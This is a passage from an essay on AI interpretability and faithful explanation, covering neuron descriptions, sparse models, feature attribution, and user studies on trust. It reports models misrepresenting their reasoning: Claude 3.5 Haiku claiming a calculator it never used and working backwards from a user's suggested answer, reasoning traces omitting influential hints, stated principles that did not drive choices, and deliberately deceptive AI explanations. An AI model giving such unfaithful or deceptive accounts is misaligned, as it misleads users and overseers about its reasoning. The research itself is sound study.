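The length of the list is also a problem. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. At 60 characters per description, a complete list would fill about 65,000 pages. That is far shorter than the weights, and people could look things up in it like a telephone directory. But the 2% to 4% of poles that were not understood in the audit would still number between 65,000 and 130,000. The list would also omit how the neurons affect one another, which is what most of the parameters determine.

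It also would not cover attention or the residual stream, the channel through which the layers pass information. The residual stream is a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. In Qwen3-32B it has only 5,120 numbers for each token, although 25,600 neurons in every layer write to it. Linsefors (2026) accepts in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that neurons may be free of superposition, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. If so, Cammarata could be right about the neurons, and the information passing between them would still be hard to read. Cammarata also leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

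In the tenant's case, the readable neurons might include one for landlords, one for damage and one for giving permission. If she saw that all three had fired, she would know that the chatbot had picked up the subject of her question, which she could already tell from the reply. She would not learn why they led to a probability of 0.7 for "Yes", or whether a photograph of the wall would have changed that probability.

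Explanations may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability research set out to explain harmful behaviour and to anticipate it in new situations, including ones unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text might fail on the strange prompts people use to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

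### Models built to be read

Researchers could also train a model to be easier to read from the start, the first of the Royal Society's two remedies. In November 2025, OpenAI showed that this can work for small language models. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so researchers have much less to trace.

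One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the right mark, single or double. The researchers traced the whole method. One neuron detects a quotation mark, a second records whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

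The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio held for a large chatbot, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the model that advises the tenant probably has thousands of times more.

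Developers therefore can't yet use sparse training to build a commercial chatbot. But it is evidence that language models are not unreadable by nature, since part of the difficulty of reading them evidently comes from how developers choose to train them.

### Partial understanding as a goal

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this aim to a brain scan for AI, and thought it unacceptable for humanity to be ignorant of how such powerful systems work.

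This goal is ambitious, but it requires much less than a full explanation. A doctor can use a scan to find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech. Nobody has a full list of a model's problems, however, so it is hard to tell when researchers have found "most" of them and met the goal. One way round this is to plant problems in a model and see whether auditors can find them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that reading neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that others had trained into models. They also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which a test of the model's answers alone might have missed. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword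 searches did, but usually worse than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It would instead choose problems that matter for safety, use whatever method worked and judge the results on measurable tasks. Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, replied the same month. He defended the more ambitious approach, arguing that a real understanding of mechanisms should hold up better when models change.

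The two sides disagree mainly about what to work on next, and neither needs a complete account of a chatbot for its research to be useful. A company might want to know whether its model contains hidden dangerous knowledge, which is a much narrower question than how the model works. The evidence so far suggests that researchers can answer some questions of that kind.

### Can people learn what a network knows?

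Even a perfect method for reading networks would be of limited use if people could not understand its results. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand, a prospect Krenn calls the "dystopia of future science". Krenn also thinks new tools, perhaps using AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

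Been Kim of Google DeepMind has used chess to test whether people can learn concepts found inside a model. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It does not generate text, but it suits this test because it learned things about chess that people never taught it. Kim and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts, keeping only those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that improved a second network's play after it trained on examples of them.

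Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried a new set of puzzles. They received no verbal explanation. All four did better on the new set, and their comments suggested they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves, although it was hard to judge how completely.

The study had only four players, and all of them saw AlphaZero's solutions, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A more important limitation is that the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which excluded whatever was hardest to teach. The study shows that some of the world's best players can learn part of what a network knows, but not how much of the rest they could learn or how much a beginner would gain from the same puzzles.

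## Faithful and plausible explanations

Chatbot users are more likely to get a picture of which words mattered, a score for each factor, or a paragraph of the model's stated reasons than to see one of its circuits, which few ever will. Any of these explanations can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful, meaning that it is accurate about the model. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to keep the two properties apart. They also saw that faithfulness is hard to test, because a direct test would compare the explanation with what the model did, and anyone who already knew that would not need the explanation.

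### Testing without a full account

For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility. They also don't accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

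Researchers therefore test indirectly, for example with a deletion test, in which they remove the factor that the explanation cites and see whether the output changes. If the tenant's chatbot attributes its "yes" to the scuff marks, they take the scuff marks out of her message and ask again. The explanation looks wrong if the probability of "Yes" stays at 0.7. One rerun is weak evidence, though, because the model samples its answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests of self-explanations must allow for this randomness, and that the existing tests may not suit self-explanations at all.

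A deletion test can also reject a faithful explanation, because a second circuit may produce the same answer once the cited factor is gone. A message with a piece missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the answer could change because of the gap itself rather than the loss of the cited factor. The most serious weakness is that the test covers only the factors the explanation names, so an explanation that names one real influence and omits three others will pass.

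A planting test looks for such omissions. Researchers add something they expect to influence the model, such as a remark that a law professor thinks the answer is "no". If the answer then switches to "no" but the explanation cites only the lease, the explanation has left out what changed the answer. But researchers can catch only the omission of influences they thought to plant, and they learn nothing if the remark doesn't change the answer. An explanation that mentions the professor may still be wrong about everything else.

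In a prediction test, an observer reads the explanation and then predicts the model's outputs for similar prompts. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to choose a factor in advance. However, a false explanation can also predict very well, just as people who believed that the sun circled the Earth could still predict when it would rise.

### Maps and stand-ins

Many tools explain a model from the outside. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an input that affect the output most. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph whose saliency maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Such maps show which parts of the input matter but not how the network uses them. In the tenant's case, a map that highlighted "scuff marks" and "keep" would fit either a "yes" or a "no".

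A researcher builds a proxy model by collecting the original model's outputs and fitting a readable model, such as a weighted sum, to them. The researcher then takes the explanation from the proxy. LIME, a popular tool, fits its proxy only to cases close to the one being explained.

Even a very good imitation may rely on different factors. Suppose a tool predicts whether people leaving jail will be arrested again, using their age and criminal record but not their race. Rudin points out that both factors correlate with race in the available data, so a fairly accurate proxy could use the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". The rule would mimic the tool's outputs and misdescribe how it works. Rudin thinks that ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. (ProPublica's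 comparison of error rates for black and white arrestees does not need that model, so the criticism leaves it standing.)

The Royal Society warned of this problem when one AI system is used to explain another. The second system may appear to perform identically to the first but rely on different features of the data or leave out important ones, so its explanation can be plausible but "detached from the actual workings of the AI". The Society also worried that such tools could fool or manipulate people, whether or not anyone intended it.

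A proxy can also match a network closely and still miss whatever makes the network better than simpler models, according to *Faithful to What?*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference. For example, if a straight-line formula reproduces 95% of the variation in a network's outputs, the network's whole advantage over the formula may lie in the other 5%, which is the part most in need of explanation.

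### Opposite models, same score

Feature attribution gives each factor a score for its contribution to an output. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have mathematical guarantees that make them look safer than a coloured map. Their scores are "complete", meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as an average case or a blank image. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model just adds up separate effects, each factor's score depends only on that factor's effect.

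Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for reasonably flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no method with these two properties can guarantee better than random guessing about how the model would respond to a change. An invented example with one factor shows why. Two models estimate the probability that a landlord may keep a deposit from the length of the tenancy alone:

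| Length of tenancy | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years (baseline) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 years | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 years | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 0.8 |

For a tenant of four years, completeness requires a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5 in both models. One more year would lower the probability to 0.5 in model A and raise it to 0.8 in model B. She might naturally read the score as "a longer tenancy raises the probability", which would be wrong about the next year in model A.

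Suppose she sees +0.5 and guesses "lower" with probability $h$. She is right about model A with probability $h$ and about model B with probability $1-h$. These probabilities always add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the score and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours a user wants to tell apart. A score of zero can also mislead, because a model's output can equal its baseline value at a point where it is changing steeply. They cite a study in which researchers took scores near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the results of clinical trials.

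The theorem is about the worst case, so a user who knew more about how models usually turn out might do better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that the methods could mislead on average too. The proof assumes that a factor can take more than a few values, so it does not directly cover a word that is either present in a prompt or absent.

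Scoring words individually is difficult when their effect depends on their combination, as with the earlier unit that fires only when "landlord" and "deposit" appear together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some of the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features. A single score for the pair "landlord" and "deposit" would at least avoid splitting the credit arbitrarily.

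Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with the relevant inputs changed. In the example, running each model once more at five years would answer the question. Anyone who can query the model therefore doesn't need the score, but a company's customers often can't query it.

### Why am I seeing this advert?

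People who can't run the system themselves depend on whatever explanation the company provides. Facebook gave its users a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?" next to adverts. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, used a browser extension to collect the explanations that real users received, and also ran their own advertising campaigns. These campaigns were in effect a planting test, because the researchers had chosen the audience themselves and could check the explanations against the true criteria.

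Andreou and colleagues reported that the explanations named at most one of the attributes an advertiser had used, and always gave the user's location as a potential reason, even when the advertiser had not used it. Quartz noted that the study suggested, but did not conclusively prove, that Facebook showed the most common attribute. If so, an advertiser who targeted mobile phone users with serious debts could expect the explanation to mention the phone but not the debts. When the information came from a data broker such as Experian, users learned the broker's name but not what it had supplied. Facebook later stopped offering advertisers data from brokers.

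The Royal Society described these explanations as "consistently misleading", while the study's own summary called them often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Most of the statements that Facebook displayed were probably true, and the problem was what it left out. Facebook's owner, Meta, has since moved towards letting AI find the audience for an advert, so even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria would now omit much of the reason why a particular person saw it.

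### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Rudin concludes that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and build models they can understand.

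The case of COMPAS lends this advice some support. Rudin reports that a model with a handful of rules predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can apply these rules without a computer and dispute any of them. Rudin's argument still has supporters. *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who writes that nobody has resolved the dilemma since Rudin posed it, and that readable models mainly lack a business case because no one will pay for a short list of conditions.

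Chatbots have no readable equivalent yet, so the argument cannot offer one as an alternative here. In this argument, a faithful explanation is one that could do the model's job, and only a complete explanation could do that. The argument does not rule out true statements about parts of the model's behaviour, such as whether the scuff marks changed one reply.

Two philosophers also defend explanations that are partly false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares tools such as LIME with idealised models in science, which are deliberately inaccurate but still help people understand their subject. For example, a physics student who ignores air resistance can still predict a stone's fall fairly accurately. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate legitimate idealisations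 from deceptive explanations.

The comparison is a good one, but the student knows that air resistance is missing and that a feather would fall differently. Someone reading an explanation from LIME, or from Facebook, is seldom told what it ignores. A partly faithful explanation is useful to people who know where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, and want them to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models and tasks or for particular kinds of input. A proxy that is wrong 10% of the time is much less dangerous if its users know that all the errors are in, say, commercial leases.

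They also warn against trusting readable designs without testing them. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation because it shows which words a model draws on, but later experiments cast doubt on whether attention weights reflected the model's reasoning.

### Carrying the one

Unlike a credit model, a chatbot can answer when someone asks it why it gave a particular output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers using circuit tracing found an example of how such an answer can go wrong. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly gave 95. When asked how it got there, the model described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

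The circuits they traced worked differently, using two parallel routes that did not involve carrying a 1. One estimated the size of the answer, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

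Work on other models makes it less surprising that the school method was missing. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, or spiral, and propose that the models add by manipulating these spirals the way a clock hand adds hours. A hand at nine o'clock moves forward five hours to two without any carrying step.

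Anthropic's researchers suggest that the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the school method. It learns to do sums separately, by being trained to predict the next token correctly, so nothing in training makes its explanation match its calculation.

Haiku's explanation is good as a justification, because the school method shows that 95 is correct. It would also do well in most tests of the model's behavior. Changing a digit changes the answer, as the explanation implies. Anyone who believed the explanation would correctly predict every sum that Haiku gets right, and might notice a problem only from the pattern of its mistakes. The researchers discovered the discrepancy by examining the model's internal computations.

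### Hints that go unmentioned

The same gap does little harm in sums, but it matters more when something improper has influenced an answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added cues to prompts that pushed language models towards particular answers, and showed that the models' written reasoning could fail to mention the cues. Those models are long obsolete and lacked the lengthy reasoning traces that developers now train models to write.

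Reasoning models at first seemed to do better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned the cues that had influenced them significantly more often than other models did, across different types of cue. It suggested this was because training with rule-based rewards, which check the final answer, might encourage more faithful reasoning.

Reasoning models still do not always disclose what influenced their answers. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with hints to the answer and checked whether the traces mentioned using them. Those of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so in only 39% of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported 74.8% in a similar test of what was nominally the same model.

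*Lie to Me* offers three likely reasons for the difference. Its hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention. The company serving the model might have updated it between the studies. And the judge, another language model, applied a broader definition of what counts as acknowledging a hint. Of these, only an update could mean that R1 had become more candid. A reported rate of "faithfulness" therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the scoring rule. A broad enough rule might even count a trace as acknowledging the hint when it mentions the hint and then falsely claims to ignore it.

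Planting tests also become less useful as models improve. Researchers can score a trace only if the hint changed the answer, and crude hints are less likely to change a stronger model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation for the faithfulness of reasoning.

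### Explanations that help with prediction

Mayne and colleagues used a prediction test instead. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people from well-known datasets and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to resign. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar person, who differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The test used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, one of which consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

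The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, the explanation would have removed a third of the errors, a gain of 33%. An explanation that made predictions worse would have a negative gain.

Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Larger models did better within the open Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among commercial models.

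Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped only because they contained sensible remarks about heart disease. They replaced each explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. The replacements were less useful, even when they came from a stronger model. A model's explanation of itself therefore appears to contain some information that other models lack. This is the best evidence so far against the view that self-explanations are entirely made up.

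The same study also counted explanations that it calls highly misleading, after which all five predictors gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (very small) | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8% |

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again sparing the women. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle is a plausible reason for the first choice, but it evidently did not determine that choice.

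Most of the failures were less sinister. On an income-prediction task, misleading explanations became more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as difficulty putting complicated criteria into words, rather than an attempt to hide bias.

The results cover yes-or-no questions about tidy lists of attributes, which are much simpler than a tenant's rambling message. Even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. The study tests whether a model behaves as its explanation implies, which is weaker than showing that the explanation describes the computation. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would pass this test even though it doesn't describe how the model adds. But this weaker kind of faithfulness is the useful one for a tenant who wants to know what the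 chatbot would say if she added a photograph.

### Training models to report on themselves

If ordinary training does not reward models for describing their workings accurately, developers could add training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability tools to produce tens of thousands of example explanations and trained models on them. The models learned to describe in plain English what a feature represents, how changes to their internal activity affect the output, and which words in a prompt influenced an answer. They could then answer some new questions of these kinds.

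As in the study by Mayne and colleagues, self-knowledge seemed to help. A model trained to explain its own computations usually explained them better than a different model trained to do so, even if the other model was much more capable.

This is promising because the training rewards explanations that agree with measurements of the model rather than with textbooks. But the explanations then depend on the quality of those measurements. If the interpretability tool misses the role of attention, or finds one of several rival circuits, the model will learn to repeat that mistake in fluent explanations.

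### When the reasoning trace matters

A self-explanation that follows an answer can't have influenced it. When the tenant asks "why?" after receiving her "yes", the "yes" is already part of the text the model is continuing, and the natural continuation is to defend it. The explanation may still be accurate, as the prediction tests suggest.

A model generates its reasoning trace before its answer and uses the tokens already written to choose each new one, so the trace can affect the answer. A network performs a fixed number of steps for each token, so a calculation too long to fit into those steps has to pass through the written text. With an easy question, the answer may in effect be settled before the trace begins. Researchers can apply a deletion test by cutting the trace short or altering a step. If the answer never changes, the text probably contributed little.

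Anthropic's researchers traced three examples in Claude 3.5 Haiku that show how much the faithfulness of a model's explanations can vary. In one, the model wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64, and its circuits did compute the square root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute, and claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers saw no sign of a calculation, only a guess.

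In the third example, the prompt repeated the cosine problem and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 after the final step of multiplying by 5. The circuits showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace changed to match, whereas the square root always came out as 8.

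The 0.8 in that trace was part of the computation, because the next step multiplied it by 5, but the trace's account of where the 0.8 came from was false. A trace can therefore pass a deletion test and still mislead its reader. The doubts about attention apply here too, because text that a model uses may not faithfully describe why it gave its answer.

Asking for the reasons before the answer doesn't solve the problem either. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that requesting an explanation may change the decision, so the tenant might get a "no" from a chatbot that would otherwise have said "yes". The reasons may then explain the "no", but they can't explain the "yes" she would have received without asking. In diffusion language models, the conclusion may also be in place before the reasoning printed above it.

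## What explanations do to lay users

The tenant can't trace a circuit inside the model, and she is unlikely to rerun her question twenty times with different words removed. When the chatbot explains why it answered "yes", she has to judge the explanation mostly by how it reads. Psychologists know a fair amount about what people look for in an explanation, and a false explanation can have most of those qualities.

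### What people want from a "why"

The Royal Society, drawing on a review by Tim Miller, reports that people tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. They accept explanations that give only some of the causes, and they often find causes more convincing than probabilities. They also treat an explanation as a conversation, so the explainer's manner affects how they receive it.

The preference for contrasts can make faithful explanations easier to give. The tenant's "why?" means "why may he keep the money, rather than having to return it?" *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for every cause, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases. If her message would have produced a "no" without the scuff marks, that fact answers her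 question. The explanation can leave out the billions of parameters that are the same in both cases.

The other two habits are less helpful. In the review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller writes that people rarely expect an actual and complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. So an explanation with two causes won't seem incomplete to the tenant, even if a third mattered more. Miller adds that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless a causal explanation comes with them.

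She might receive the explanation "In the training data, questions worded like yours were usually followed by 'yes'," or "Scuff marks count as damage, so the landlord may deduct the cost." The first could well be closer to what happened in the model, but most people would prefer the second.

Developers have a reason to supply the explanations people prefer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that people favour longer and more detailed explanations, and that developers often fine-tune language models on human preferences. If the people who rate the outputs can't see whether an explanation is faithful, they can only judge how it sounds, so fine-tuning on their ratings can produce misleading explanations even if nobody intends to deceive.

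### Zips and can openers

People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which researchers call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the standard experiment, by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items such as zips and can openers worked. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, their scores were lower than at first. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts and children too.

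*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The question "How does this work?" can refer to either. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may easily mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow explanation from a trusted source for a deep one. This prediction is plausible, but Rozenblit and Keil measured what people think of their own knowledge, not how they react to an explanation from a machine.

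### A model that anyone could follow

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do much better with a model that they can understand completely, as they should if poor explanations were the whole problem. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up weighted features. The simplest version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Participants who saw those two weights had a full explanation in the strict sense, because it was complete, faithful and easy to understand.

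In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but every version predicted the same price for any given ordinary flat. Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at working out what the model would predict. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

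Participants then saw a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

The likely reason is information overload, since people studying the weights may not notice that the flat is unusual. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, and those who could see the weights became better at correcting the model. In the fourth experiment, a note pointed out the unusual flats, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

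A short warning about an unusual flat helped these participants more than a full explanation of the pricing model did. Pricing flats from a short list of numbers is very different from reading legal advice, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a full explanation of a chatbot, if one existed, would protect its users.

### Reasons for wrong answers

Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. "Explanation" here means reasons offered in support of the answer, which may have nothing to do with why a model gave it.

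| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The figures for wrong answers are high partly because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones.

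On these figures, an explanation raises a user's accuracy by 11 points when the chatbot is right and lowers it by 4.6 points when the chatbot is wrong. Explanations would therefore raise overall accuracy for any chatbot that is right more than about 30% of the time. With one that is right 90% of the time, users would be right in about 72% of cases with explanations and 63% without. But they would be right in 90% of cases if they accepted every answer unread, so the gain is not a strong argument for explanations. The explanations help by making people agree with the chatbot more often, which doesn't help a tenant who gets a wrong answer.

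Explanations also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, the share likely to ask one fell from 71.4% to 28.2% with an explanation. The fall was almost as large when the answer was wrong.

Some people did read closely. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were unplanned, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

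An explanation's length can have a similar effect to its presence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Their score was how often they had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations barely conveyed.

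In a second experiment, long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The models tested, including GPT-3.5, are now obsolete, but the finding concerns readers, who have changed much less.

### False reasons

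Explanations can also be used to harm users deliberately. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people each rate 20 statements before and after receiving feedback from an AI. Some of the feedback was deliberately false. Half the participants received only a verdict of "true" or "false", and the other half also received a reason written by GPT-3.

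A false verdict on a news headline misled people about whether it was true, and a false explanation misled them further, though by less. On a five-point scale, the verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against false explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false explanation of it. But people were less convinced by false explanations of false headlines when the reason given would not have supported the verdict even if it were true.

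The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. That claim comes from an analysis of how far people changed their ratings, which the researchers had not registered in advance. If participants already leaned towards the truth, an honest explanation had less room to shift their ratings.

One of the printed examples is also wrong. It labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This may be a labelling mistake, and it concerns the trivia questions, not the headlines. However, the researchers had each checked the explanations independently, so it is also a reminder of how easily readers accept a confident explanation.

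### Watching the model "think"

Many chatbots now show their reasoning trace, usually as a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgements.

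| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full traces raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support their conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. One-sided arguments came closer to having that effect, though they raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points. Arguments on both sides look best, but with 25 people per group, each figure for wrong answers rests on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

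More tellingly, participants in the same study said that 56.5% of the full traces and 83.0% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. R1 had generated the traces on its way to the answers, whereas another model had written the arguments afterwards. Participants therefore felt best informed about R1's reasoning by the text least connected to it, although a trace is not necessarily faithful and a raw one can be long and tedious.

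The layout of the reasoning also affects how well users find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound examples. With a format that sets out a plan and then carries it out, they located 57.1% and wrongly reported an error in 19.2% of sound examples. Yet slightly more people preferred the plan format (13 votes to 11). The margin is small, but it shows that users' preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find mistakes.

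Companies can also write a chatbot's "thinking" to influence users. *Watching AI Think* (2026) compared chatbots that displayed emotionally supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts or no thoughts. The displays changed how empathetic and trustworthy people found the chatbot, and the study describes visible thinking as a form of self-presentation.

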